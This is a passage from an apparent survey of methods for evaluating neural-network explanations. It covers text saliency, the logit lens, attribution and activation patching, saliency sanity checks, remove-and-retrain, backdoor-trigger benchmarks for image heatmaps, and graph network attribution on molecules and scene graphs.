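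Li and colleagues used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for service, location, rooms and value. These ratings usually rise and fall together, so for each aspect they selected the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the others. They explained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network that uses attention over words and sentences. The removed phrases mostly matched the aspect in question. The LSTM required more removals, which sometimes included passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

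The evidence for this is four example reviews, with no average set sizes or error rates. The classifiers were also weak. The LSTM predicted the right rating for rooms in 29.8% of cases and the memory network in 39.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing. If a prediction is uncertain, a small set of words that flips it may include little of what the prediction was based on.

### Turning hidden states into words

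Image researchers could look at a picture that maximised a hidden feature. The same search on text produces a list of vectors that are not words. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, got around this by looking up the nearest real words. They studied convolutional networks that classify sentences, where each position in the first hidden layer depends on five neighbouring words. Their method has three steps:

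1. Score each position by the dot product of its activations a with the gradient of the class score, and keep the top three.
2. For each position, start from random embeddings X and adjust them to maximise a·a′ − λ₁‖X‖² + λ₂·Sim(X). Here a′ holds the activations that X produces, and Sim(X) is the average cosine similarity between its vectors.
3. Average the resulting vectors and list the vocabulary words with the most similar embeddings.

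The Sim term keeps the vectors close together, because the average of very different vectors might not resemble any word. One negative review compared a film to a conversation with a character from *The Simpsons*. The lists for this review included "terribly", "awkward", "unwatchable" and "brainless", none of which were in the review. They also included "ship" and "jonah", which are harder to explain.

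To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took five words for each of the three positions and fed the 15 words back into the network. The network assigned them the same class as the original sentence in 93.4% of cases for film reviews (two classes) and 84.3% for news articles (four classes). Both rates are well above chance, but the test is lenient because the method searches for inputs that reproduce activations supporting the predicted class. The words should therefore support that class even if they misrepresent what the position detected in the sentence.

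Language models allow a more direct translation because they already contain a step that turns hidden features into words. A transformer such as GPT-2 updates a vector for each token layer by layer, then multiplies the final vector by an output matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which applies this step to the vector h at an intermediate layer by computing softmax(W·h).

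In GPT-2, guesses from early layers were often nonsense or words of the right part of speech, and guesses from later layers approached the final prediction. After "model with 175", for example, an intermediate guess was "million", but the final guess was a comma and the correct token was "billion". Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, which may keep the intermediate vectors in a form that the output matrix can convert into token scores.

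The logit lens translates features into a possible next word, rather than projecting them back onto the input as a deconvolutional network does. In GPT-2, the intermediate vectors almost never decoded to the token at their own position, so it would be a mistake to read them as descriptions of that token.

The logit lens works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that its output was uninterpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and introduces a version with a learned translation for each layer. Researchers still use the original. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it to find the layers where a model that is counting letters suppresses the correct answer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts it to the last ten layers because earlier readings can be unreliable. The survey *Understanding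 AI from the Inside* (2026) objects that the logit lens is correlational, so a word decoded from a layer may play no part in the prediction. Testing whether it does requires changing the layer and running the rest of the model.

### Input reduction and other tests of text saliency

If importance scores are right, deleting the least important words should leave the important ones. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. The paper scored each word by the dot product of its embedding and gradient, which selected the same words for removal as scoring words by deleting each in turn.

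In one example, a network had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. Input reduction cut the question to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

This was typical. When Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest possible version of each input, questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures both shrank to 2.3 words on average. In a third task, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. People, unlike the networks, couldn't answer well from the reduced text. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When shown the reduced text next to the same number of randomly selected words, people chose each almost equally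 often.

Feng and colleagues mostly blame the networks' overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data, rather than errors in the importance scores. In another example, the paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, and deleting it hardly changed the network's confidence. The low score was therefore faithful to the network, although it looks absurd to a person. The paragraph also stays intact while words are deleted from the question, and a network that has learned which phrases make likely answers may hardly need the question.

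The individual scores were unstable, however. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average length of the reduced paragraph questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

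Ding and Koehn tested the plausibility and faithfulness of gradient methods on language models. For plausibility, they used grammar as a guide to the right explanation. If a model predicts a plural verb, some plural noun should score higher than every singular noun. For faithfulness, they trained a smaller model to imitate each language model and measured the correlation between the two models' importance scores for the same text. The table gives their results on newspaper sentences, with correlations for cases where the model predicted the correct verb form. QRNN is a faster relative of the LSTM.

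| Model | Method | Share of grammar tests passed | Correlation with the imitating model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.325 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.548 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.208 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.043 |
| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.259 |
| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.160 |
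| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.584 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.239 |

The plain gradient does about as well as random scores on the grammar test. SmoothGrad is best for the transformer and integrated gradients for the other two, so a method that works on one architecture may not suit another. The correlations are harder to interpret because the smaller model may reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case a low correlation could be correct.

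### Token attribution on large language models

A language model produces a whole response, so researchers usually explain the log-probability of a fixed response or of one token in it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient times input, occlusion, ReAgent and other methods on six models. ReAgent replaces each token with plausible alternatives, which keeps the text closer to natural language. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) evaluates attributions on models with up to 32 billion parameters using two tests, one that sets the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and one that does this to all the other tokens. These are the same as the deletion and preservation tests on images.

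Some of these tests can favour a method just because it gives every token a high score. They remove less information from tokens with higher scores, so such a method leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same amount of information on average.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of the prompt and the earlier output on each new token, then traces these influences back to the prompt. On two question-answering datasets with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics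 problems, the average gain was 16%.

Context ablation deletes sentences or documents from the prompt to find which ones a response relied on. It requires only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. But *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deletion had a limited effect with every method it tested, because a model can also produce plausible text from what it learned in training. A sentence may therefore get a low score even if the model would have relied on it without that training.

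### Replacing an internal activation

Researchers often want to know which components of a language model matter, as well as which words. They can test a component with activation patching. For example, a good model completes the prompt "After Tom and Ann went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Ann". Researchers run the model on this prompt, but replace the component's activation a with its activation a′ from a second prompt in which the names are swapped. The component's effect is the resulting change in the score of "Ann" relative to "Tom".

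This is occlusion inside the network, with replacement values taken from another real sentence. The model therefore produces each of these values itself, although they may never occur together with the rest of the first prompt's activations. The drawback is that every component requires its own run.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If M is the output measure, the estimate for one component is

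(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

which is gradient times input with a′ as the baseline. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. The estimate can fail completely. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared it with real replacements on 100 pairs of prompts like the one above. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. When they replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, it rose to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

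*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed evaluation, with errors measured for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7.4% and 68.7% of the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component, which a second-order term can capture. Suppose M = a², a = 1 and a′ = 3. The true change is 8, but the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second-order term, ½ × 2 × 2², adds the missing 4. For real networks this term is only approximate, so they also divide the change from a to a′ into five steps and correct each one.

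| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on most of the name tasks but hardly helps with factual recall, where errors remained between 32% and 64% across all models. This can't be entirely because the factual prompts had a random token in place of a real one, a less natural change than swapping names. A number-comparison task also used random tokens, and its errors were between 7% and 44% even without the correction.

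A rough estimate may be enough to choose which components to test exactly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, found that attribution methods and learned masks were best at locating the components responsible for a task. But choosing components by estimate can miss important ones. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th.

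The reliability of the estimates also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, so the estimates need to be checked on each model. Zhang and Wang mention a method called Guided-AP, which measures the effects of a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

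## Two tests of whether image heatmaps reflect the model

Unlike an estimate from attribution patching, a heatmap can't be checked against an exact answer, so for years people judged heatmaps largely by whether they looked sensible. In 2018, two papers from Google Brain proposed tests that don't depend on appearance. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. The other deletes the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels and checks whether a newly trained network can still classify the pictures.

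### Randomising the weights and the labels

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a method that produces the same map with trained and random weights can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output layer down, until no trained weights remained, and compared the maps at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged.

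In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them, which could only memorise its training pictures. It gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanations would have nothing to do with how scans relate to diagnoses.

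Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 (a convolutional network trained on ImageNet) and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the maps' values, and by structural similarity, which compares the averages, variation and pattern of small patches.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
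| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Signs change, outlines remain |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values stayed correlated, and the bird was still recognizable in the heatmap for an example photograph after several stages of randomization.

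Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but that result depends on the similarity measure. By structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

### Why random weights can draw convincing outlines

An edge detector is a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network, yet its output resembles some saliency maps. It also outlines the object in the image, where people expect the evidence to be.

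Adebayo and colleagues show how a gradient can act as an edge detector in a network with one convolution, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. For a single row of pixels, a filter with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ computes

r(i) = w₁·x(i−1) + w₂·x(i) + w₃·x(i+1)

and the output is the sum of the positive responses. Let a(i) be 1 where r(i) is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel i is then

a(i+1)·w₁ + a(i)·w₂ + a(i−1)·w₃

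It depends on the picture only through which nearby responses are positive. That pattern is constant in an even area and changes at an edge. Here is a row that goes from dark to bright and continues evenly on both sides, with two arbitrary filters:

| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, weights 2, −3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
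| Gradient, weights −1, 3, −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both gradients mark the edge, although neither filter has learned anything. A filter with only positive weights would miss the edge, but a network has many filters.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient changed a lot in the deep networks. For guided backpropagation, Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that found the method partly reconstructs the input. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, which keeps the black background of an MNIST digit at 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape remains visible.

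### Replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. The digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. Their similarity would then be weak evidence about the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network, so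 guided backpropagation passes this version of the test.

The evidence, which consists of example maps, refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the weaker original finding that it hardly changes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish the methods.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the test on Inception and on BERT, a transformer they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On images, leaving out the multiplication by the input in integrated gradients roughly halved the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. On text, the maps changed strongly with or without the multiplication, and the median similarity was near zero.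 An embedding has no visible outline to preserve, and adding up its attributions into one score per word lets positive and negative values cancel. A method that fails the test on images may therefore still pass it on other kinds of input.

A more basic problem is that noise passes the test easily. One factor in the structural similarity of two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as the best possible result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this favours the plain gradient, whose maps resemble noise.

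Binder and colleagues also point out that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a smooth lake surface, no choice of weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the lake should get a low score before and after randomisation. When they randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores themselves stayed correlated with the original ones, because the network's skip connections carry information around that layer. In an occlusion test that used blurred patches, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They conclude that the randomisation test can't rank methods.

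Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026, with mixed results. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps, so a method that produced new random noise each time would score close to the maximum. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a method whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, but a structural similarity of only about 0.5. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found near-perfect scores for Grad-CAM at every level of model accuracy and took this to suggest that the scores don't suit Grad-CAM.

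### Removing the top pixels and retraining

In an ordinary deletion test, the network may fail only because it was not trained on such damaged pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

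Their test, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A good map should make it fall sharply.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of the methods on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), training five networks for each setting. They compared the results with random deletion and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. These are the accuracies after deleting 90% of the pixels:

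| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing deleted | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
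| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The three common gradient methods did worse than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of deletion, but in their figures guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when they deleted only 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse, with an accuracy of 83.14% on Food-101, hardly below the accuracy on intact pictures. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than all the other methods.

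The surprising result is partly due to how the rankings treat negative values. The basic rankings put pixels with large negative values last, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking the pixels, the three methods did slightly better than random, which is still poor but less damning than the results in the table.

### A new network and the shape of the hole

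A faithful map can fail this test because the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its red head, although the wings would identify it equally well. A faithful map highlights the head. If we delete the head from the images and train a new network on them, it learns to use the wings. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the map fails the test.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and therefore test several levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant parts are gone. They also tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones remained.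 So retraining fixes the problem it was meant to fix, but the test then measures how much information about the label remains in the picture.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example in which this test goes wrong. The label always equals the first of two pixels. One map highlights the pixel a particular model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another map always ranks the first pixel higher, whatever the model does. Deleting the first pixel removes all information about the label, so the map that ignores the model gets the better score.

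The shape of the deleted area matters too. Song and colleagues compared deleting random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same size, on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share deleted | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered holes from the neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Blurring a map makes its top pixels clump together, and it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons even though it can't add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Grad-CAM slightly beat the paper's own method there until that method's maps were smoothed.

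This casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that both methods tend to remove whole objects. They may find the object because the network relies on it, but their scores are weak evidence of this because a random rectangle can score as high.

In another test, Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel very slightly so that the network picks the wrong class. They then undo the changes in the order given by the heatmap and measure how quickly the correct class recovers. This leaves the network and the look of the picture unchanged. Ordinary SmoothGrad came first among 16 methods, although it had done worse than random in remove-and-retrain. However, the small changes follow the network's gradient, which may give gradient methods an advantage.

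### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by building a network for which they know part of what a correct heatmap should show. One way is to plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and giving those images a chosen wrong label. The network learns to predict that label whenever the trigger appears, so a good heatmap for such a prediction should highlight the trigger.

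Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, trained 36 networks with triggers of different colours, shapes, textures, positions and sizes. Six of the seven methods they tested failed to highlight the whole trigger. The exception needs no access to the network's internals.

Requiring a heatmap to highlight the whole trigger may be too strict, since a network might recognise a square by one corner. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) also tests how the highest-ranked pixels affect the prediction. The test replaces those pixels in a picture with a trigger with the original pixels from the clean version, then checks whether the network still predicts the wrong label. The network stays the same throughout, and the replacement pixels come from a real photograph of the same scene.

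They compared nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, using visible and nearly invisible triggers. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients and related methods did best on traffic signs and performed more consistently across datasets. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps can't pick out single pixels. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger. Making triggers more visible did not make them easier to find.

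Gradient methods did consistently better with absolute values, which is consistent with the effect of squaring in remove-and-retrain. But the comparison didn't include occlusion, LIME, learned masks or relevance propagation, so it doesn't show whether gradient methods are better than those.

The basic gradient methods therefore look much better here than in remove-and-retrain. But a trigger is an unusually favourable case because it is one compact or faint pattern that decides the prediction by itself. By contrast, evidence for a dog's breed may be spread over its head, fur and legs, with no single part decisive.

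### What a pass rules out

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A method can pass them and still reveal nothing about how the network classifies. For example, a method could turn the network's weights and the picture into a random number, use that number to choose a rectangle, and mark the rectangle as important. New weights would move the rectangle, so the method would pass both the weight and the label test. Going by Song and colleagues' figures, it would also beat random pixels in remove-and-retrain.

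This method would fail a trigger test because the rectangle would usually miss the trigger. Passing a trigger test shows that a method can find one known cause in a network built to have it, but doesn't show how well the method works on an ordinary network with many weaker causes. A failure is easier to act on. Someone looking for a fault in a trained network has good reason to reject a map that would look the same if the network had learned nothing, at least for the kind of picture on which the method failed.

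## Image methods carried over to molecules and scene graphs

*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) extends image explanation methods to graph networks. An image is a lattice-shaped graph, so a formula that scores positions in a feature map can also score the nodes of a molecule.

They used the same network design for every task. Three of Kipf and Welling's graph convolution layers give each node 128, then 256, then 512 features. The readout averages each feature over all nodes, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages, which is the same arrangement CAM requires in an image network.

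### Scores for nodes instead of pixels

Let x(n) be the input features of node n, and hₖ(n) its k-th feature after the last layer. With N nodes and class weights wₖ, the class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₙ hₖ(n)

Pope and colleagues adapted three of the methods from earlier sections:

- Gradient: ‖ReLU(∂S/∂x(n))‖, the length of the node's gradient vector after setting its negative entries to zero.
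- CAM: ReLU(Σₖ wₖ · hₖ(n)).
- Grad-CAM: ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · hₖ(n)), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂hₖ(n) over all nodes.

Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map here apart from a constant factor, as they do in any image network that CAM applies to. Pope and colleagues also averaged the Grad-CAM maps of all three layers.

They added excitation backpropagation, which gives the class a probability of 1 and passes it back through the network. Each layer divides the probability it receives among the values that fed into it, in proportion to each value times its weight, ignoring negative weights. A node's score is the average probability that reaches its input features. A contrastive version subtracts a map of the evidence against the class.

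CAM is simpler on a graph than on an image because each node keeps its own row of features and the map needs no enlarging. But a node's features also depend on its effective neighbourhood, as *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (2019) calls it, which grows by one step per layer. After three layers, the features of an atom in a six-membered ring depend on the whole ring and on some atoms outside it.

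The four-node chain a–b–c–d shows why this matters. Suppose that only c has a non-zero feature, that there are two layers with all weights equal to 1, and that the readout averages the four nodes:

| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.223 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.223 |
| CAM | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

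The gradient is nearly even across the nodes, because in this example it doesn't depend on which node has the feature. CAM ranks c first, but d scores almost as high, and nearly two thirds of the CAM total goes to nodes whose input is zero. Excitation backpropagation assigns its entire score to c. A high CAM score on an atom therefore shows where evidence ended up after message passing, and that evidence may have come from a neighbour. Image networks with large receptive fields have the same problem.

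### Scene graphs and molecules

A scene graph describes a photograph as a set of objects joined by relationships. Pope and colleagues took their scene graphs from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that crowd workers had described in free text. Each node is an object with a box around it, and its features are 2,048 numbers that the image network Inception v3 computes from the contents of the box. The researchers merged all relationships, such as "on" or "next to", into one kind of edge.

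One task was to distinguish country from urban scenes (7,129 graphs), and another was to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes (16,261 graphs). The labels came from keyword searches, so "country" covered pictures that matched words such as "farm", "cow" or "sheep". A single object could therefore determine the label, which makes these tasks fairly easy to explain with scores for individual nodes.

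In the molecular tasks, the node features describe each atom's type, valence and other properties. BBBP records whether each of about 2,000 molecules crosses the blood-brain barrier, and BACE records whether each of 1,512 molecules inhibits the enzyme β-secretase. TOX21 is a collection of toxicity tests, from which Pope and colleagues used the test for activation of the oestrogen receptor, with 6,192 molecules.

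The networks classified four of the five datasets well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.96 on test data (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). TOX21 was harder, at 0.88. Only 13% of its molecules are positive, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.35. Some of the TOX21 predictions being explained may therefore be wrong.

### Fidelity, contrastivity and sparsity

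People can usually tell whether a heatmap lies on the dog, but most can't tell whether it lies on the right atoms. Pope and colleagues give this as their reason for using numerical measures in a companion paper on the molecular tasks, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). For each graph they computed one map per class and scaled the two maps together so that all the values added up to 1. They then defined three measures:

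- Fidelity is the drop in accuracy after occluding every node with a value above 0.01.
- Contrastivity is the number of nodes marked for exactly one of the two classes, divided by the number marked for at least one.
- Sparsity is the share of nodes marked for neither class.

A worked example in Pope and colleagues' supplementary material uses a molecule of 29 atoms. CAM marks 14 of them, each for only one class, so contrastivity is 14/14 = 100% and sparsity is 1 − 14/29 = 52%. This sparsity is unusually high, as CAM's average on the same dataset was only 6%.

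The table gives the averages, with contrastivity and sparsity in per cent.

| Measure | Method | Country/urban | Indoor/outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | Gradient | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| | CAM and Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| | Grad-CAM, all layers | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| | Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
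| | Contrastive version | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Contrastivity | Gradient | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| | CAM and Grad-CAM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Grad-CAM, all layers | 58.4 | 59.9 | 41.1 | 29.2 | 44.0 |
| | Excitation backpropagation | 29.7 | 68.4 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 49.1 |
| | Contrastive version | 81.5 | 73.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Sparsity | Gradient | 11.7 | 14.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
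| | CAM and Grad-CAM | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| | Grad-CAM, all layers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Excitation backpropagation | 60.9 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 51.4 | 30.1 |
| | Contrastive version | 59.4 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 31.3 |

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size. It has the highest contrastivity, and they rank it second for fidelity. The gradient has the highest fidelity, but they rule it out for class-specific explanations because it marks the same nodes for both classes. For large graphs, where nobody can inspect every node, they suggest contrastive excitation backpropagation because it marks the fewest nodes.

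The gradient's high fidelity means little because the method marks more than 99% of the atoms in the molecules, so the test removes almost the whole molecule. On BACE, excitation backpropagation matches the gradient's fidelity of 0.38, although the atoms it marks for either class make up only about half of the molecule.

Grad-CAM's perfect contrastivity also seems to follow largely from the set-up. In a network with two classes and a softmax, each training step changes the two classes' weights for a feature by equal and opposite amounts, so weights that start out small end up nearly opposite. A node whose weighted sum is 3 for one class then has a sum of about −3 for the other, and the ReLU keeps only the 3. Nearly every node is therefore marked for exactly one class, which gives high contrastivity and low sparsity whether or not the map is faithful. The gradient method can mark a node for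 both classes because it applies the ReLU to each input feature separately. A node's gradient usually has both positive and negative entries, so some remain for either class.

Yuan and colleagues object to contrastivity for the more general reason that two classes may share patterns, so their explanations needn't differ. They keep the other two measures but recommend comparing methods' fidelity only at equal sparsity, for example by marking the top 30% of nodes with each method.

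They also split fidelity in two. Let p(G) be the probability of the class that the network originally predicted for graph G, and let m be the marked part:

- Fidelity+ is the average of p(G) − p(G without m). Higher is better.
- Fidelity− is the average of p(G) − p(m alone). Lower is better.

Fidelity+ and Fidelity− correspond to deletion and preservation on images, and they can disagree in the same way. If a network computes max(a, b) and an explanation marks only a, both scores are 0, which is the worst result here for Fidelity+ and the best for Fidelity−. For min(a, b), both are 1, which reverses the ratings.

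Yuan and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on BBBP with 30% of each molecule marked. Fidelity+ was 0.204, compared with 0.121 for random marking, and Fidelity− was 0.046, compared with 0.217. These scores show that Grad-CAM finds atoms that matter to the network, and they are better evidence in its favour than its contrastivity.

### From marked atoms to chemical groups

Chemists are often more interested in functional groups, small arrangements of atoms that give a molecule a certain property, than in single atoms. Pope and colleagues looked for such groups by joining neighbouring marked atoms into connected pieces. For each piece that occurred more than ten times, they divided its count in the Grad-CAM explanations by its count in the data, so that pieces wouldn't rank first just because they were common.

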